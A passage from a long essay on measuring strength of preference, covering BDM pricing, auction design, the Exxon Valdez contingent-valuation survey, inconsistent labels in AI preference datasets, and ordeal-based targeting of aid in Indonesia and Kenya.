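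Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) separated these accounts in *The causes of preference reversal* by adding a third option, a certain sum of money, to each pair of bets. Suppose someone chooses the likely bet over the long shot, but prices the likely bet at 6 and the long shot at 9. She then chooses between each bet and 8 for certain. If she takes the 8 over the long shot, she overpriced the long shot. If she takes the long shot over the 8, and the 8 over the likely bet, her choices are circular.

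About two thirds of the reversals that Tversky and colleagues could classify came from overpricing the long shot alone. In another 18%, people also underpriced the likely bet. Only about 10% were circles. The reversals remained when they dropped the random sale to test whether BDM was the cause. In that version, participants knew they would play either the bet they had chosen from a pair or the one they had priced higher, so only the order of their prices counted.

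"The Causes of Preference Reversal" (1990) concludes that people give an attribute more weight when it is on the same scale as their answer. A gamble's payoff is in money, so it counts for more when people set a price than when they choose. The same reversal occurred without gambling, when people often chose a smaller sum sooner over a larger sum years later but put a higher price on the larger one.

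The evidence for overpricing is strong, but it doesn't rule out circular preferences. A later experiment on sums paid at different dates found reversals about as often as Tversky and colleagues had, even after allowing for imprecise answers. It also found many circular choices, and prices that were too high for both options. Collins and James (2015) had people answer in probabilities rather than money, and conclude that the form of the answer and randomness in people's choices together account for reversals. In 1996 James Cox and Grether reduced reversals by having people bid repeatedly in an auction and showing them the results of each round. Prices and choices can therefore become more consistent with practice, though a single price from a newcomer remains doubtful.

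This is a problem for anyone who infers strength of preference from a price. Whitfill and Slocum favoured willingness to pay over choices because it can distinguish a spelling mistake from dangerous medical advice. The casino results suggest that it may also distort how strong a preference appears. If two improvements to a chatbot's answer matter equally to a user, and one of them would save her $500, she might well put a higher price on that one because its benefit is already in dollars. This is a guess based on gambles, but a developer could test it by asking users for both prices and choices.

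### A card worth two dollars

Players in the casino had to judge what a bet was worth, which is hard. Timothy Cason and Plott (2014) removed that difficulty in an experiment reported in *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition*. They gave each student a card that the experimenters would exchange for $2, and asked for a selling price under the BDM rules. The right answer was $2, but only about 17% gave it, and most people still got it wrong on a second try.

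Cason and Plott argue that many students mistook the procedure for a first-price auction, in which people get or pay the price they name, as the food banks do. Suppose the drawn price can be anything up to $6. A student who thinks she will receive her own asking price, provided the draw is at least that high, should ask for more than the card's $2 value. If she asks for s, she gains s − 2 with probability (6 − s)/6, so her expected gain is highest at s = $4. If draws can go up to $8, she should ask for $5. Asking prices that rise with the range of the draw are therefore a sign of this mistake, since the card is still worth $2.

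They took this as a general warning that a choice made by someone who has misunderstood the situation does not reveal a preference. The warning could apply to much of behavioural economics, including the endowment effect, the finding that people ask more for an object they own than others would pay for it.

Other researchers accept that people make these errors but dispute the cause. Bull, Courty and colleagues broadly reproduced the mispricing in *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects* (2019). In *Game form recognition in preference elicitation, cognitive abilities and cognitive load* (2019), Drichoutis and Nayga reasoned that if people mistake BDM for a first-price auction, they should do so more often when they are also doing another mental task. They gave participants such a task and found no evidence of the mistake. Björn Bartling, Florian Engl and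 Roberto Weber replaced the single price with a list of prices and asked people whether they would trade at each one. In *Game Form Misconceptions Do Not Explain the Endowment Effect* (2014), they report that the endowment effect survived even among participants who had shown that they understood the task.

The practical answer is to teach people the procedure or make it simpler. In 2005 Plott and Kathryn Zeiler found that after instruction and paid practice rounds, people asked no more for a mug than others would pay. But economists are still working out how much teaching is enough. Park (2025) registered a trial, *Identifying the Most Efficient Training Method for the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak (BDM) Mechanism*, that ranks several methods by cost, from plain instructions upwards. *BDM Design Elements Pre-Analysis Plan* (Horlick, Palma and Drichoutis, 2026) sets out experiments on why stated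 values change with the range of the drawn prices. They should not, but a good deal of evidence shows that they do. Drawing prices up to $50 instead of $20, for example, can change people's answers even though their preferences are the same.

These errors do less harm to comparisons. If everyone overprices everything by a similar amount, the procedure can still show which of two goods people value more, but it is much less reliable for measuring exactly how much they value each one.

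### An auction that is easier to get right

People also make mistakes in second-price auctions. When John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin ran sealed-bid versions in the 1980s, prices settled about 11% above the level honest bidding would have produced. In rising-price auctions, where a clock shows the current price and bidders drop out when they like, prices soon came close to the honest level. In theory the two formats are equivalent, because in both a bidder only has to choose one maximum price.

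The economist Shengwu Li described the difference in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2017). Li calls a strategy obviously dominant if, at any point where a person might depart from it, the best she could get by departing is no better than the worst she could get by sticking to it.

Suppose the same $10 object is sold in a sealed second-price auction. If the bidder bids honestly, she may lose the auction and gain nothing. If she bids $14 and everyone else bids $1, she gains $9. The honest bid isn't obviously best, because its worst outcome is worse than the best outcome of bidding $14. To see that it is best, she has to compare the two bids against each possible set of rival bids. When everyone else bids $1, for example, an honest bid also gains her $9.

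In a clock auction, a bidder never needs to reason through the separate cases. Suppose the item is worth $10 to her and the price is $7. If she leaves, she gets nothing, and if she stays, planning to leave at $10, she gets nothing at worst. Once the price reaches $10, leaving still gets her nothing, and staying can get her nothing better. At each price she only compares staying with leaving, and the honest choice is never worse. Li proves that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when a person who can't reason through the separate cases could still recognise that it is the best one.

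In Li's own experiments, too, people came closer to honest bidding with the clock than with sealed bids, so the advantage of rising prices is well supported. Li's explanation for it is less well supported. Another team repeated the study with intermediate formats, in which bidders first only saw a clock after bidding, then bid on the clock, and then also learned when others dropped out. Li's theory predicts that the improvement comes from bidding on the clock, but that step made no significant difference, while seeing the clock and learning when others dropped out did.

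BDM could also be run with a clock. The experimenter draws a price and hides it, the price on the clock rises, and the buyer gets the mug if the clock reaches the hidden price before she drops out. She then reasons as she would in the auction. The price list that Bartling and colleagues used is similar in that it splits one hard question into many easy ones.

Even experts can be mistaken about which rules reward honesty. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) describes how Google wrongly told advertisers, when it began to auction advertising space, that bidding their true value was always best. Google sold several slots at once and charged each winner the next-highest bid for each click. Suppose a click is worth $10 to an advertiser, the top slot brings 100 clicks and the lower slot 80, and two rivals bid $9 and $2. An honest bid of $10 wins the top slot at $9 a click, for a profit of $100.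 A bid of $5 wins the lower slot at $2 a click, for a profit of $640. People can also fail to see that honesty is their best choice. Graduating doctors in the United States rank the hospitals where they would like to train, and not all of them realise that an honest ranking is, for practical purposes, their best one.

### What it costs to exaggerate

Under BDM, a person who overstates her price risks having to buy at a loss and gains nothing in return. This improves on rating scales, where Ana risked nothing by answering 10. People still report too much, as the students with the $2 cards did, but by mistake, and it costs them money. Practice, clocks and lists can reduce these mistakes, but on a rating scale they would only help people exaggerate more skilfully.

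The price still depends on income, as it did for the hospitals and the vote buyers, so it can't be used to compare how much different people care. Giving everyone the same $20 doesn't fix this, because any money a poorer user keeps is worth more to her. Researchers working in Uganda have suggested a correction for a related problem. They also ask for each person's price for an unrelated "benchmark" good, and use it to adjust for whatever makes her prices high or low in general. A developer could go further and compare people by the ratio of the two prices, but this assumes that the benchmark good is worth the same to everyone.

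An AI system that used the procedure would need something it could sell to one user and withhold from another, such as an hour with a slower but better model. It would have to turn away some people who offered a reasonable price because the drawn price was higher, and users would have to trust that the draw was random. To apply BDM to the amounts that Whitfill and Slocum collected, a developer would give each labeller some money, draw a price and deliver either the better or the worse answer. Labellers would also have to want the answer for themselves, and people paid to judge replies to a stranger's medical question do not. For a decision that affects everyone at once, such as how formal a shared model should be, no one can buy the outcome alone, so the developer would need payments like the ones Sun and colleagues tested.

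The incentive to be honest also disappears if the system uses the stated price for anything besides the sale. Suppose again that the draw runs from $0 to $20 and the object is worth $10 to her, but the system gives her more say in other decisions if her price is high. If each extra dollar she states brings her influence worth 10 cents, she does best to state $12. Compared with stating $10, this gains her influence worth 20 cents, while the risk of a bad purchase costs her 10 cents on average. If each extra dollar brings influence worth 50 cents, she does best to state $20, the highest price that can come up.

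## Putting a price on the Exxon Valdez spill: when the question creates the answer

The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure works only for things that can be sold to individual buyers, and an unspoiled stretch of Alaska can't be sold to one household. On 24 March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran onto a reef in Prince William Sound and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil. Most Americans would never see the Sound, but many minded what the oil did to its beaches and birds. Economists call the value people place on something they will never use its passive use value. Purchases don't reveal this value, so the State of Alaska, which was preparing to sue Exxon, hired a team to ask American households what they would pay to prevent another such spill. This method is called contingent valuation because the answers are contingent on the scenario in the survey.

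A lot of money depended on whether a court would accept the survey answers. In 1989 a federal appeals court had ruled that the public could claim compensation for lost passive use under two anti-pollution laws. Jerry Hausman, Gregory Leonard and Daniel McFadden later put the direct loss from spoiled recreation in the Sound at $4 million, as Carson (2012) notes in *Contingent Valuation*. The survey that Richard Carson led for Alaska put the loss of passive use at nearly $3 billion.

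### A vote on escort ships

*Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003) describes how six focus groups and four pilot surveys were used over 18 months to prepare the survey. Interviewers then visited a random sample of homes across the country, and 75% of eligible households took part. The interviewers spent almost half of each 40-minute interview explaining the spill and a plan to prevent another, in which two Coast Guard ships would escort every tanker through the Sound for ten years. Oil companies would pay a special tax, and each household a one-time federal tax.

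Interviewers mentioned some good reasons for voting against the plan, such as having more important things to spend money on. They then asked whether the respondent would vote for it if it cost her household a sum that the researchers had assigned at random.

| Cost to the household | For | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 67% | 30% | 3% |
| $30 | 52% | 39% | 9% |
| $60 | 51% | 44% | 6% |
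| $120 | 34% | 59% | 7% |

People who voted for the plan then heard a higher price, and everyone else heard a lower one. If someone accepted $30 but refused $60, the most they would pay was somewhere between the two. From 1,043 pairs of answers, the researchers estimated how many households would pay at least each amount. The median was about $30. They multiplied it by the number of English-speaking households, roughly 90 million, to get $2.8 billion.

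The researchers chose the median to be cautious. Total welfare depends on the mean, which was higher because a few households would pay a great deal. To find the lowest mean that fits the answers, the researchers assumed that each household would pay only the lowest amount in its range. About 9% of households would pay more than $250. Counted at $250 each, they add $22 to the average, and all the other households add about $32, for a mean of $53.60 and a total of $4.87 billion. Those 9% therefore account for two fifths of the total. Like the labellers' median, the median here ignores how strongly the keenest people feel, but the mean depends on the largest and least certain answers.

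In 1991, Exxon settled with the state and federal governments for $1 billion in damages, on top of more than $2 billion it spent on cleanup and restoration. Carson says the team shared its results with Exxon before the settlement. But the final report came out afterward, and accounts differ on how much the survey influenced the two sides.

### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Exxon had hired its own researchers, at the Research Triangle Institute in North Carolina, to test the method. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, report that Exxon did not influence their choice of experiments. In the best-known one, they asked 1,205 shoppers in two Georgia malls what they would pay, through higher prices, for wire nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. Each shopper read that the nets would save 2,000,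 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year, with about 400 shoppers reading each number.

The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. A hundred times as many birds raised the average by only 10%, so the implied value of a bird fell from 4 cents to less than a twentieth of a cent. Economists call this insensitivity to scope. If the answers hardly depend on the amount of damage, a court cannot use them to decide how much a polluter should pay for a particular spill.

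The psychologist Daniel Kahneman suggested that people answer by picturing a single exhausted bird with oil on its feathers and offering an amount that matches how the picture makes them feel, so the number of birds has little effect on what they offer.

The experiment had weaknesses. Shoppers filled in the form in about ten minutes, and the researchers discarded 29% of the answers, mostly because people gave no number or wrote zero as a protest. Michael Hanemann, a member of the Alaska team, pointed out that the form also described the deaths as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population, so shoppers who thought in percentages would have seen three small numbers. This is a good reason to doubt that people would always ignore a hundredfold difference, but it also supports the critics on another point, since different wording could have changed the answers.

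### The panel's conditions

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the federal agency that was writing the rules for oil-spill damages, asked a panel to settle the dispute. Two Nobel laureates in economics, Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, chaired it. In 1993 the panel concluded that a well-run survey could be "reliable enough to be the starting point of a judicial process". It set strict conditions, including

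- a random sample of the population with a high response rate
- interviews in person
- a yes-or-no vote on a programme at a stated cost, instead of an open question
- an accurate description of the programme, tested in advance
- cautious choices wherever the design could push the total up or down
- further questions to check what respondents had understood and why they voted as they did.

The panel also said it would consider a survey unreliable if the answers did not vary adequately with the size of the damage. The Alaska survey had met most of the panel's conditions in advance, but it couldn't test this one directly because it described the same spill to everyone. As indirect evidence, Carson and colleagues reported that respondents were willing to pay more if they expected a future spill to do more damage than the *Exxon Valdez*, and less if they doubted that the escort ships would work.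 People paying for protection would be expected to answer this way, but someone who had already voted for the plan might also have exaggerated the danger to justify her vote.

Later studies randomly assigned people to value different amounts of the same good, and in most of them people offered more money for larger amounts. The result of this comparison, called a scope test, can depend on who answers. In *Estimating the Benefits to Florida Households from Avoiding Another Gulf Oil Spill*, a study of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, a random sample passed the test, while a sample of internet volunteers failed it and may have overstated what they would pay.

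The defenders' evidence shows that insensitivity to scope is not inevitable, but the test is easy to pass. An average of $80 for 2,000 birds and $100 for 200,000 would pass if the sample were large enough. Economic theory doesn't determine how large the second figure should be, because people may care less about each additional bird. So a survey can pass the test and still leave the court unsure whether the damages should be $3 billion or $1 billion.

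### Finding a preference or making one

On one reading of this dispute, each person has a stable strength of preference that some surveys measure badly, so better interviews should bring the answers closer to the truth. On the other, people put an answer together when asked, from whatever the question brings to mind. Slovic called this the construction of preference, and John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson argued in 1993 that people choose among several ways of making a decision, depending on the task. The casino players' prices disagreed with their choices, which fits the second reading, since setting a price drew their attention to the winnings.

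In a 2003 study, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, a trackball, wine and chocolates. Each student first wrote down whether she would buy each product at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of her social security number. She then stated the most she would pay, under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak rules and with real money. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. Psychologists call this pull toward an arbitrary number anchoring.

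The students still ranked the two products consistently, with more than 95% offering more for the keyboard than for the trackball. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered $26 for the trackball and those in the bottom fifth offered $9, but both groups offered about twice as much for the keyboard. The arbitrary digits changed how much students offered but barely changed the ratio between the two prices. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the exercise with ordinary goods in 2012 and found very little anchoring, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

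Something similar may have happened in the Alaska survey. When $60 was the first price people heard, 51% voted for the plan. Only 46% of those who started at $120 would pay $60, and only 26% of those who started at $30 would. Carson and colleagues attribute such drops to what people infer from a second price. Someone who has just agreed to $30 may suspect that the government would waste the extra $30, and someone who hears a lower price may expect a worse programme. On either explanation, people's answers depended on more than how much they valued the escort ships. Still, using only the first answers lowered the researchers' cautious estimate of the mean by less than $2.

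People also answer differently when they can compare options. Christopher Hsee (1996) asked students what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger one ($27 versus $19), but students who saw only one offered more for the smaller ($24 versus $20). Anyone can judge a torn cover, but it is hard to know whether 20,000 entries is a lot without another dictionary to compare. The shoppers in Georgia had the same problem, since each saw only one number of birds.

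### Unsteady labels in AI training data

Labellers also have to judge things they may never have thought about. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some labellers' answers are non-attitudes, meaning answers from people who have no opinion but respond anyway. The political scientist Philip Converse described the problem in 1964, after finding that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related.

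The researchers examined two public datasets. In PRISM, people rated chatbots' replies, and the researchers found 44 cases in which someone rated an identical reply twice and gave ratings at least 15 points apart. One person rated a chatbot's "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. One of them gave 100 to a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for the same thing.

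Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes because they judged that the content gave people no plausible reason to feel strongly. The figure describes only cases chosen for their inconsistency. PRISM participants also rated several replies side by side, so the greeting may have scored 10 next to a friendlier one and 100 next to a dull one. If so, its rating changed for the same reason as the price of the dictionary.

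They then measured how inconsistent each labeller in PluriHarms was and compared the more consistent half with the rest. Their main reported result is that keeping only consistent labellers changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. In the underlying simulation, which drew five labellers at a time, 17 verdicts changed when all five came from the more consistent half and 11 when all five came from the other half. They also report that filtering moved average ratings by more than 13 points, but that is the gap between the two halves. Removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about 6 or 7 points.

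Their measure of inconsistency is also questionable. It compares how much a labeller's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary overall. By this measure, someone who gives every privacy request 20 and every weapons request 90 looks perfectly consistent, while someone who judges each request on its details looks erratic. The less consistent half also rated requests as less harmful, so a developer who removed those labellers might be removing a more permissive view. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether such filtering would produce better reward models.

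Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether labellers would notice if someone changed their answers. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies. After some choices, a new page showed the reply they had picked and asked for their reasons. Four times per person, the page secretly showed the other reply instead. People pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. Psychologists call the failure to notice such a swap choice blindness. One participant chose a reply that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other reply, which described Lucifer as a planet, for being specific and accurate.

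This is weaker evidence against stable preferences than it looks. People may notice a swap and say nothing, and in 34.5% of cases the reasons they gave matched the reply they had originally chosen. That figure is less certain because language models did the first sorting of the reasons. The participants also had no stake in the replies, and real labelling tools don't swap answers. Wu's experiment shows that people often can't tell which of two unfamiliar texts they picked a moment earlier, but not that they picked at random.

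Unreliable labels shrink the measured strength of a preference before they change the ranking. Suppose a labeller would pick the better answer nine times in ten, which is a gap of 2.2 in the Bradley-Terry model. If 16% of her labels are then reversed at random, the better answer wins only 77% of the time and the gap shrinks to 1.2, but the order stays the same. Wu found this pattern after deliberately reversing labels in a real dataset. Reversing about 16% of them halved the average gap between scores in a small reward model, and reversing 33% halved it in a larger one, while the models' accuracy in picking the better answer fell only slightly.

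### Noise, context or nothing at all

For greetings, there may well be no strength of preference to measure. If someone rates the same reply 10, 50 and 100 in the same circumstances, we have no reason to think a fourth rating would be closer to the truth. Even then, averaging many ratings would correctly show that they are close to indifferent, as long as their errors don't lean in one direction.

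In the bird study, most shoppers offered some money, so they probably cared about birds, but their answers did not depend on how many birds the nets would save. They may have had a stable wish to help but no opinion about the number. If so, a survey can measure how much they want to help, but it can't give a price per bird.

Anchoring and the dictionaries show that context affects people's answers. A researcher can hold the context fixed by giving everyone the same starting price or always showing both options. This makes comparisons fairer, and people valued the keyboard at about twice as much as the trackball whatever the starting price. Fixing the context also makes answers repeatable, but it doesn't make them correct. No starting price is the right one, and a court that has to set damages needs a dollar amount as well as a ratio.

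The same distinction weakens one of the Alaska team's best arguments. Two years after the original survey, the University of Chicago's National Opinion Research Center repeated it and got almost identical results. That rules out a fluke, but if people build their answers from the questionnaire, a second group given the same one would build much the same answers.

A better test is whether an answer predicts what the same person does later in a different setting. Credit votes on abortion passed this test because they predicted the length of the letters people wrote to their senators months later. So on familiar issues, at least some of the strength people report exists before anyone asks. The sceptical argument is much stronger against dollar amounts for unfamiliar things.

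### What it costs to exaggerate

Suppose the escort ships are worth $50 to a household, and an interviewer asks for the most it would pay for them. The household pays nothing when it answers. If it expects a $30 bill regardless of its answer, and thinks a larger answer makes the programme more likely, its best answer is the largest number the interviewer will believe. If it expects to be billed the amount it names, it does better to say zero and hope others will pay for the ships.

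A yes-or-no vote at a fixed price removes both temptations under certain conditions, which Carson and Theodore Groves set out in 2007. Respondents must care about the outcome and believe that the survey might influence the decision. The government must be able to make everyone pay if the programme goes ahead, however they answered. The survey must ask only one question, and the answer must not affect later offers. Voting yes then only makes the programme slightly more likely to go ahead at the stated price. A household that values the programme at $50 therefore does best to answer honestly, voting yes at $30 and no at $60, whatever other people say. The follow-up questions in the Alaska survey broke the one-question condition, so Carson and colleagues treated those answers with more caution.

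The incentive is tiny, though. If one respondent's answer had a one in 10,000 chance of deciding the matter, an honest vote at $30 would be worth a fifth of a cent to the household. That satisfies the theory, but it would hardly make anyone think carefully or stop someone who enjoys voting for a good cause.

Hypothetical payments tend to be higher than real ones. Kevin Boyle, who worked on the bird study with Desvousges and colleagues, recalls early tests that compared what people said they would pay for deer-hunting permits with actual payments. The stated amounts were 25% too high in one experiment, 33% too high in another and accurate in a third. A 2005 review of 28 studies by James Murphy and colleagues found that the typical stated amount was about a third higher than the real one, and that a few were many times higher. These results show that people overstate what they would pay, but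 not that they do so to gain influence.

Protest answers, by contrast, lower the estimate. In the mall study, 95 people wrote zero and gave reasons such as "the oil companies should pay", while 31 others gave amounts so large that the researchers discarded them as outliers. In the Alaska survey, 18% of respondents volunteered that Exxon should pay for the escort ships, and they were much less willing to pay than similar people who did not object. Adjusting for these protests raised the median from $30 to $37. A protester's zero doesn't measure how much she cares, and she may be angrier about the spill than anyone else in the sample.

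Researchers get honest answers from the yes-or-no vote by asking each household only whether the programme is worth more to it than a stated price. They ask different households about different prices, which shows how strength of feeling varies across the population but doesn't measure it precisely for anyone. As with the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, the reason to be honest disappears if an AI developer also gives more weight to users who accept a high price.

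## Making people travel and queue for aid: an experiment in Indonesia

Households in the Alaska survey gave up nothing when they voted for escort ships, while food banks and casino players paid for what they wanted. A government that gives cash to the poor can hardly charge them for it, but it can ask for time and trouble, on the theory that the people who want the money most will put up with the most to get it. Economists call such a requirement an ordeal. Eyal and Herlitz, two philosophers who write about ordeals in health care, give waiting times, travel and form-filling as examples.

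### Who a queue keeps out

The classic argument for ordeals comes from Nichols and Zeckhauser's *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (1982). Suppose one claimant would gain 100 from a payment and another would gain 10, and officials can't tell them apart. If the time and annoyance of qualifying are as bad for each of them as losing 11, the second stays at home, while the first still comes and ends up 89 better off.

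A queue can select the people who value aid most if waiting is equally burdensome for everyone. Suppose two claimants value some aid at 10 and 4, and each must wait five hours for it. If each loses 1 for every hour spent waiting, the total loss is 5, so only the first claimant stays. But suppose the first is a mother who is paid by the day and has nobody to mind her children, so she loses 3 an hour, while the second is a pensioner with a free afternoon, who loses only 0.5 an hour. She would now lose 15 by waiting and he would lose 2.5, so she goes home and he collects the aid.

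A burden therefore screens well when it is no harder on the people who need the benefit most than on everyone else. Nichols and Zeckhauser looked for burdens that are lighter for those in greater need. For instance, an insurer might pay for treatment only in hospital. Most seriously ill patients would want to be there anyway, so the rule burdens them little, but it puts off people with minor complaints.

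They apply the same idea to people who hide their income. Suppose a government gives $5,000 a year to anyone who reports earning $1,000, and some recipients secretly earn another $9,000. The government could replace $2,000 of the cash with basic housing of the same value. Honest recipients would have rented such housing anyway, so they lose nothing. Those with hidden incomes would rather live somewhere better, so the package is worth less to them.

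It isn't obvious that making people queue for poverty relief favours the poor. The usual argument for queues is that an hour costs a high earner more in lost wages, but richer people may also have a motorbike, a bus fare or someone to send in their place.

### Two ways to find the poorest households

In *Self-Targeting*, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2016) tested this with the Indonesian government during the 2011 expansion of a cash programme called PKH. PKH paid poor families with children or a pregnant mother about $130 a year, on average, for up to six years. The government wanted to reach roughly the poorest 5% of households but couldn't observe how much a family spent, so officials predicted it with a formula. The formula used about 30 questions about things officials could see, such as the roof material or whether the family owned a motorbike.

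The formula misclassified many households. Even the poorest rarely had more than a 40% chance of passing, while some households that spent twice the limit had a 5 to 10% chance.

The researchers randomly divided 400 villages into two equal groups. In one group, officials followed their normal procedure. They started from a list of households in an earlier poverty survey, let village leaders add names, interviewed people at home and automatically enrolled those who passed. In the other group, households had to travel to a registration site, queue and answer the questions there. Before registration, a local charity held meetings where it explained that the programme was for the very poor and gave examples of the questions, but not the formula.

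Applying took at most about half a day and cost the average household $1.70 in travel, fares and lost earnings. The researchers had surveyed almost 4,000 households before anyone in the villages heard about the programme, so they knew how much each family really spent and could check which ones applied.

### Who applied and who got the money

Poorer households were much more likely to apply. About 61% of households at the 5th percentile of spending applied, compared with 39% at the median, 21% at the 75th percentile and 10% at the 95th.

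| | Officials visited homes | Households had to apply |
|---|---|---|
| Households interviewed | 35% | 38% |
| Households that received money | 4.3% | 3.7% |
| Poorest 5% that received money | 7% | 16% |
| Better-off half that received money | 2.5% | 1% |

Recipients in villages where people had to apply spent 21% less per person than recipients elsewhere. But this comparison included only 159 recipients, and the gap shrank to 11%, which chance could explain, when the researchers compared villages in the same area. When they added 745 recipients from a later survey, the gap was 18 to 19% with either method.

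Whether a family applied also gave officials information that the formula did not capture. Some families spend more than their houses suggest, perhaps because a relative sends money. Alatas and colleagues found that, among households with the same predicted spending, those that actually spent twice as much had about half the odds of applying. They also simulated a programme that interviewed everybody with the same test, which would be too expensive in practice. Its recipients would still have been richer than the recipients who had applied for themselves.

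Under this method, about 40% of the very poorest households never applied, and 84% of the very poorest received nothing. The normal procedure missed even more of them, possibly because officials never met many of the poorest families. The simulated programme that interviewed everyone would have missed fewer, but it would have given money to many more families who didn't qualify.

### What a longer journey added

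If the burden of applying separated rich from poor, a heavier burden should have separated them better. The researchers therefore also randomly varied the distance to the registration site, from an average of 0.27 kilometres to an average of 1.83.

| Share of households that applied | Nearby site | Distant site |
|---|---|---|
| Below the poverty line | 59% | 53% |
| Above the poverty line | 39% | 34% |

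The longer journey put off poor and better-off households about equally. Poor households were about one and a half times as likely to apply as better-off ones, whether the journey was short or long. The experiment could have missed a small difference, but probably not one as large as the difference between the two groups of villages. In a model that the researchers fitted to the data, waiting six times as long reduced the share of households that applied only from 37.9% to 35.4% and left the programme's effect on poverty practically unchanged.

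Alatas and colleagues argue that a small burden had a large effect, and a larger one added little, mainly because better-off households expected to fail the test. Suppose the programme is worth $400 to a family and applying costs $2. A family with a 30% chance of passing expects to gain $120, and would apply even at several times the cost. A family with a 0.3% chance expects to gain only $1.20, so the $2 cost keeps it at home. Doubling the cost to $4 changes the decision only for families whose chances lie between 0.5% and 1%.

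In the fitted model, this explanation accounts for nearly all the sorting. When the researchers assumed that every household expected the same chance of success, the predicted share applying at the distant site was about 46% both above and below the poverty line.

The explanation is plausible, but it needs an extra assumption. A household with median spending had a 3.6% chance of passing. Six years of payments are worth roughly $400 today at the 22% interest rate the researchers assume, so such a household could expect about $14 from an application that cost less than $2. Yet most such households didn't apply. The model accounts for this with a further cost of applying, worth about $8 on average, which the researchers inferred from people's decisions and didn't measure. Embarrassment doesn't seem to be the reason, because only one of 237 people who had not applied mentioned fear of looking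 poor. The model also predicted that 72% of households below the poverty line would apply at a distant site, but only 53% did. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that asking people to apply improved the list of recipients, and weaker evidence about why.

This is a mixed result for measuring how much people care. The trip to the registration site was informative mainly because people faced an eligibility check there. The model implies that without the check, the households willing to make the trip would have been hardly any poorer than those who stayed at home.

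### When the waste is worth it

Feeding America redistributes the shares that food banks spend on cereal, and money that one person pays goes to someone else, but nobody receives the hours that people spend in a queue. Zeckhauser's *Strategic Sorting* describes ordeals as burdens that bring no direct benefit to others, and therefore as pure loss.

In Indonesia the loss to applicants was small. About ten households applied for each one that got money, and each application cost $1.70, so applicants gave up roughly $18 for each recipient, who got about $780 in total. After accounting for this loss, Alatas and colleagues calculated that applications reduced poverty by 29 to 41% more than the normal procedure on the same budget. They measured poverty by how far households fall below the poverty line. Their calculation counts people's time and money but leaves out the $8 of other costs in their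 own model, so it may somewhat understate the cost of applications.

The loss can also be larger than the benefit of finding the right person. Suppose there is only enough aid for one of the two earlier claimants, who value it at 10 and 4 and lose 1 for each hour they queue. After five hours in the queue, the first claimant is 5 better off. A coin toss would produce an average gain of 7 with no queue. Even a wait of just over four hours, the shortest that deters the second claimant, leaves a gain of only about 6.

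With two claimants, the shortest effective wait beats a coin toss only if one of them values the aid more than three times as much as the other. The example from Nichols and Zeckhauser easily meets this condition, since 89 is much more than 55, the average of 100 and 10. If the aid can be divided, equal shares do at least as well as the coin toss, and better if the first half is worth more to people than the second.

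The computer scientists Jason Hartline and Tim Roughgarden worked out the general rule in *Optimal Mechanism Design and Money Burning* (2008). They had computer networks in mind, which can slow down a user's traffic more easily than they can charge for it. For a queue, the rule depends on what share of the remaining people give up with each extra hour of waiting. If that share rises as the wait gets longer, people value the prize fairly similarly, and a longer wait mostly wastes the time of those who stay, so a lottery is best. If the share falls, a few people want the prize far more than the rest, and it is worth making people compete by waiting. If it rises over some lengths of wait and falls over others, the best method combines a lottery with waiting. Hartline and Roughgarden assume that the organiser knows how values are spread across the population, but not each person's value.

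The economist Daniele Condorelli reached similar conclusions in *What Money Can't Buy* (2012), which also covers prizes of different quality and claimants with visible differences. If the organiser can see something that predicts need, such as age or the state of a roof, and the share giving up would rise with the wait, it does better to rely on what it can see and ask for no effort.

These results measure how much someone values a prize by the burden she would bear for it. They don't solve the problem of the mother in the queue, whose time is worth six times as much as the pensioner's. A rule that treats her leaving early as a sign of indifference will get her preference wrong, even with the ideal waiting time.

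### Vouchers in Kenya and closed offices in America

In *Targeting health subsidies through a nonprice mechanism* (2016), Pascaline Dupas, Vivian Hoffmann, Michael Kremer and Alix Peterson Zwane report a test of a very light burden in Kenya. Chlorine solution makes drinking water safe, but many households never use it if a programme gives it to everybody. The researchers gave some households free chlorine directly and gave others vouchers that they had to redeem every month.

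The vouchers reduced the amount of chlorine that the programme had to supply by 60 percentage points, but the share of households with chlorine in their stored water fell by only one percentage point. Nearly all the people who didn't redeem a voucher would not have used the chlorine anyway. This is unusually good evidence that a burden can measure how much people want something, because the researchers tested the water instead of relying on what people said.

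In *Who Is Screened Out?* (2019), Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li found the opposite in the United States. After the Social Security Administration closed some of the local offices where staff help people apply for disability benefits, applications in the surrounding areas fell by about 10%, and the number of people who received benefits fell by 16%.

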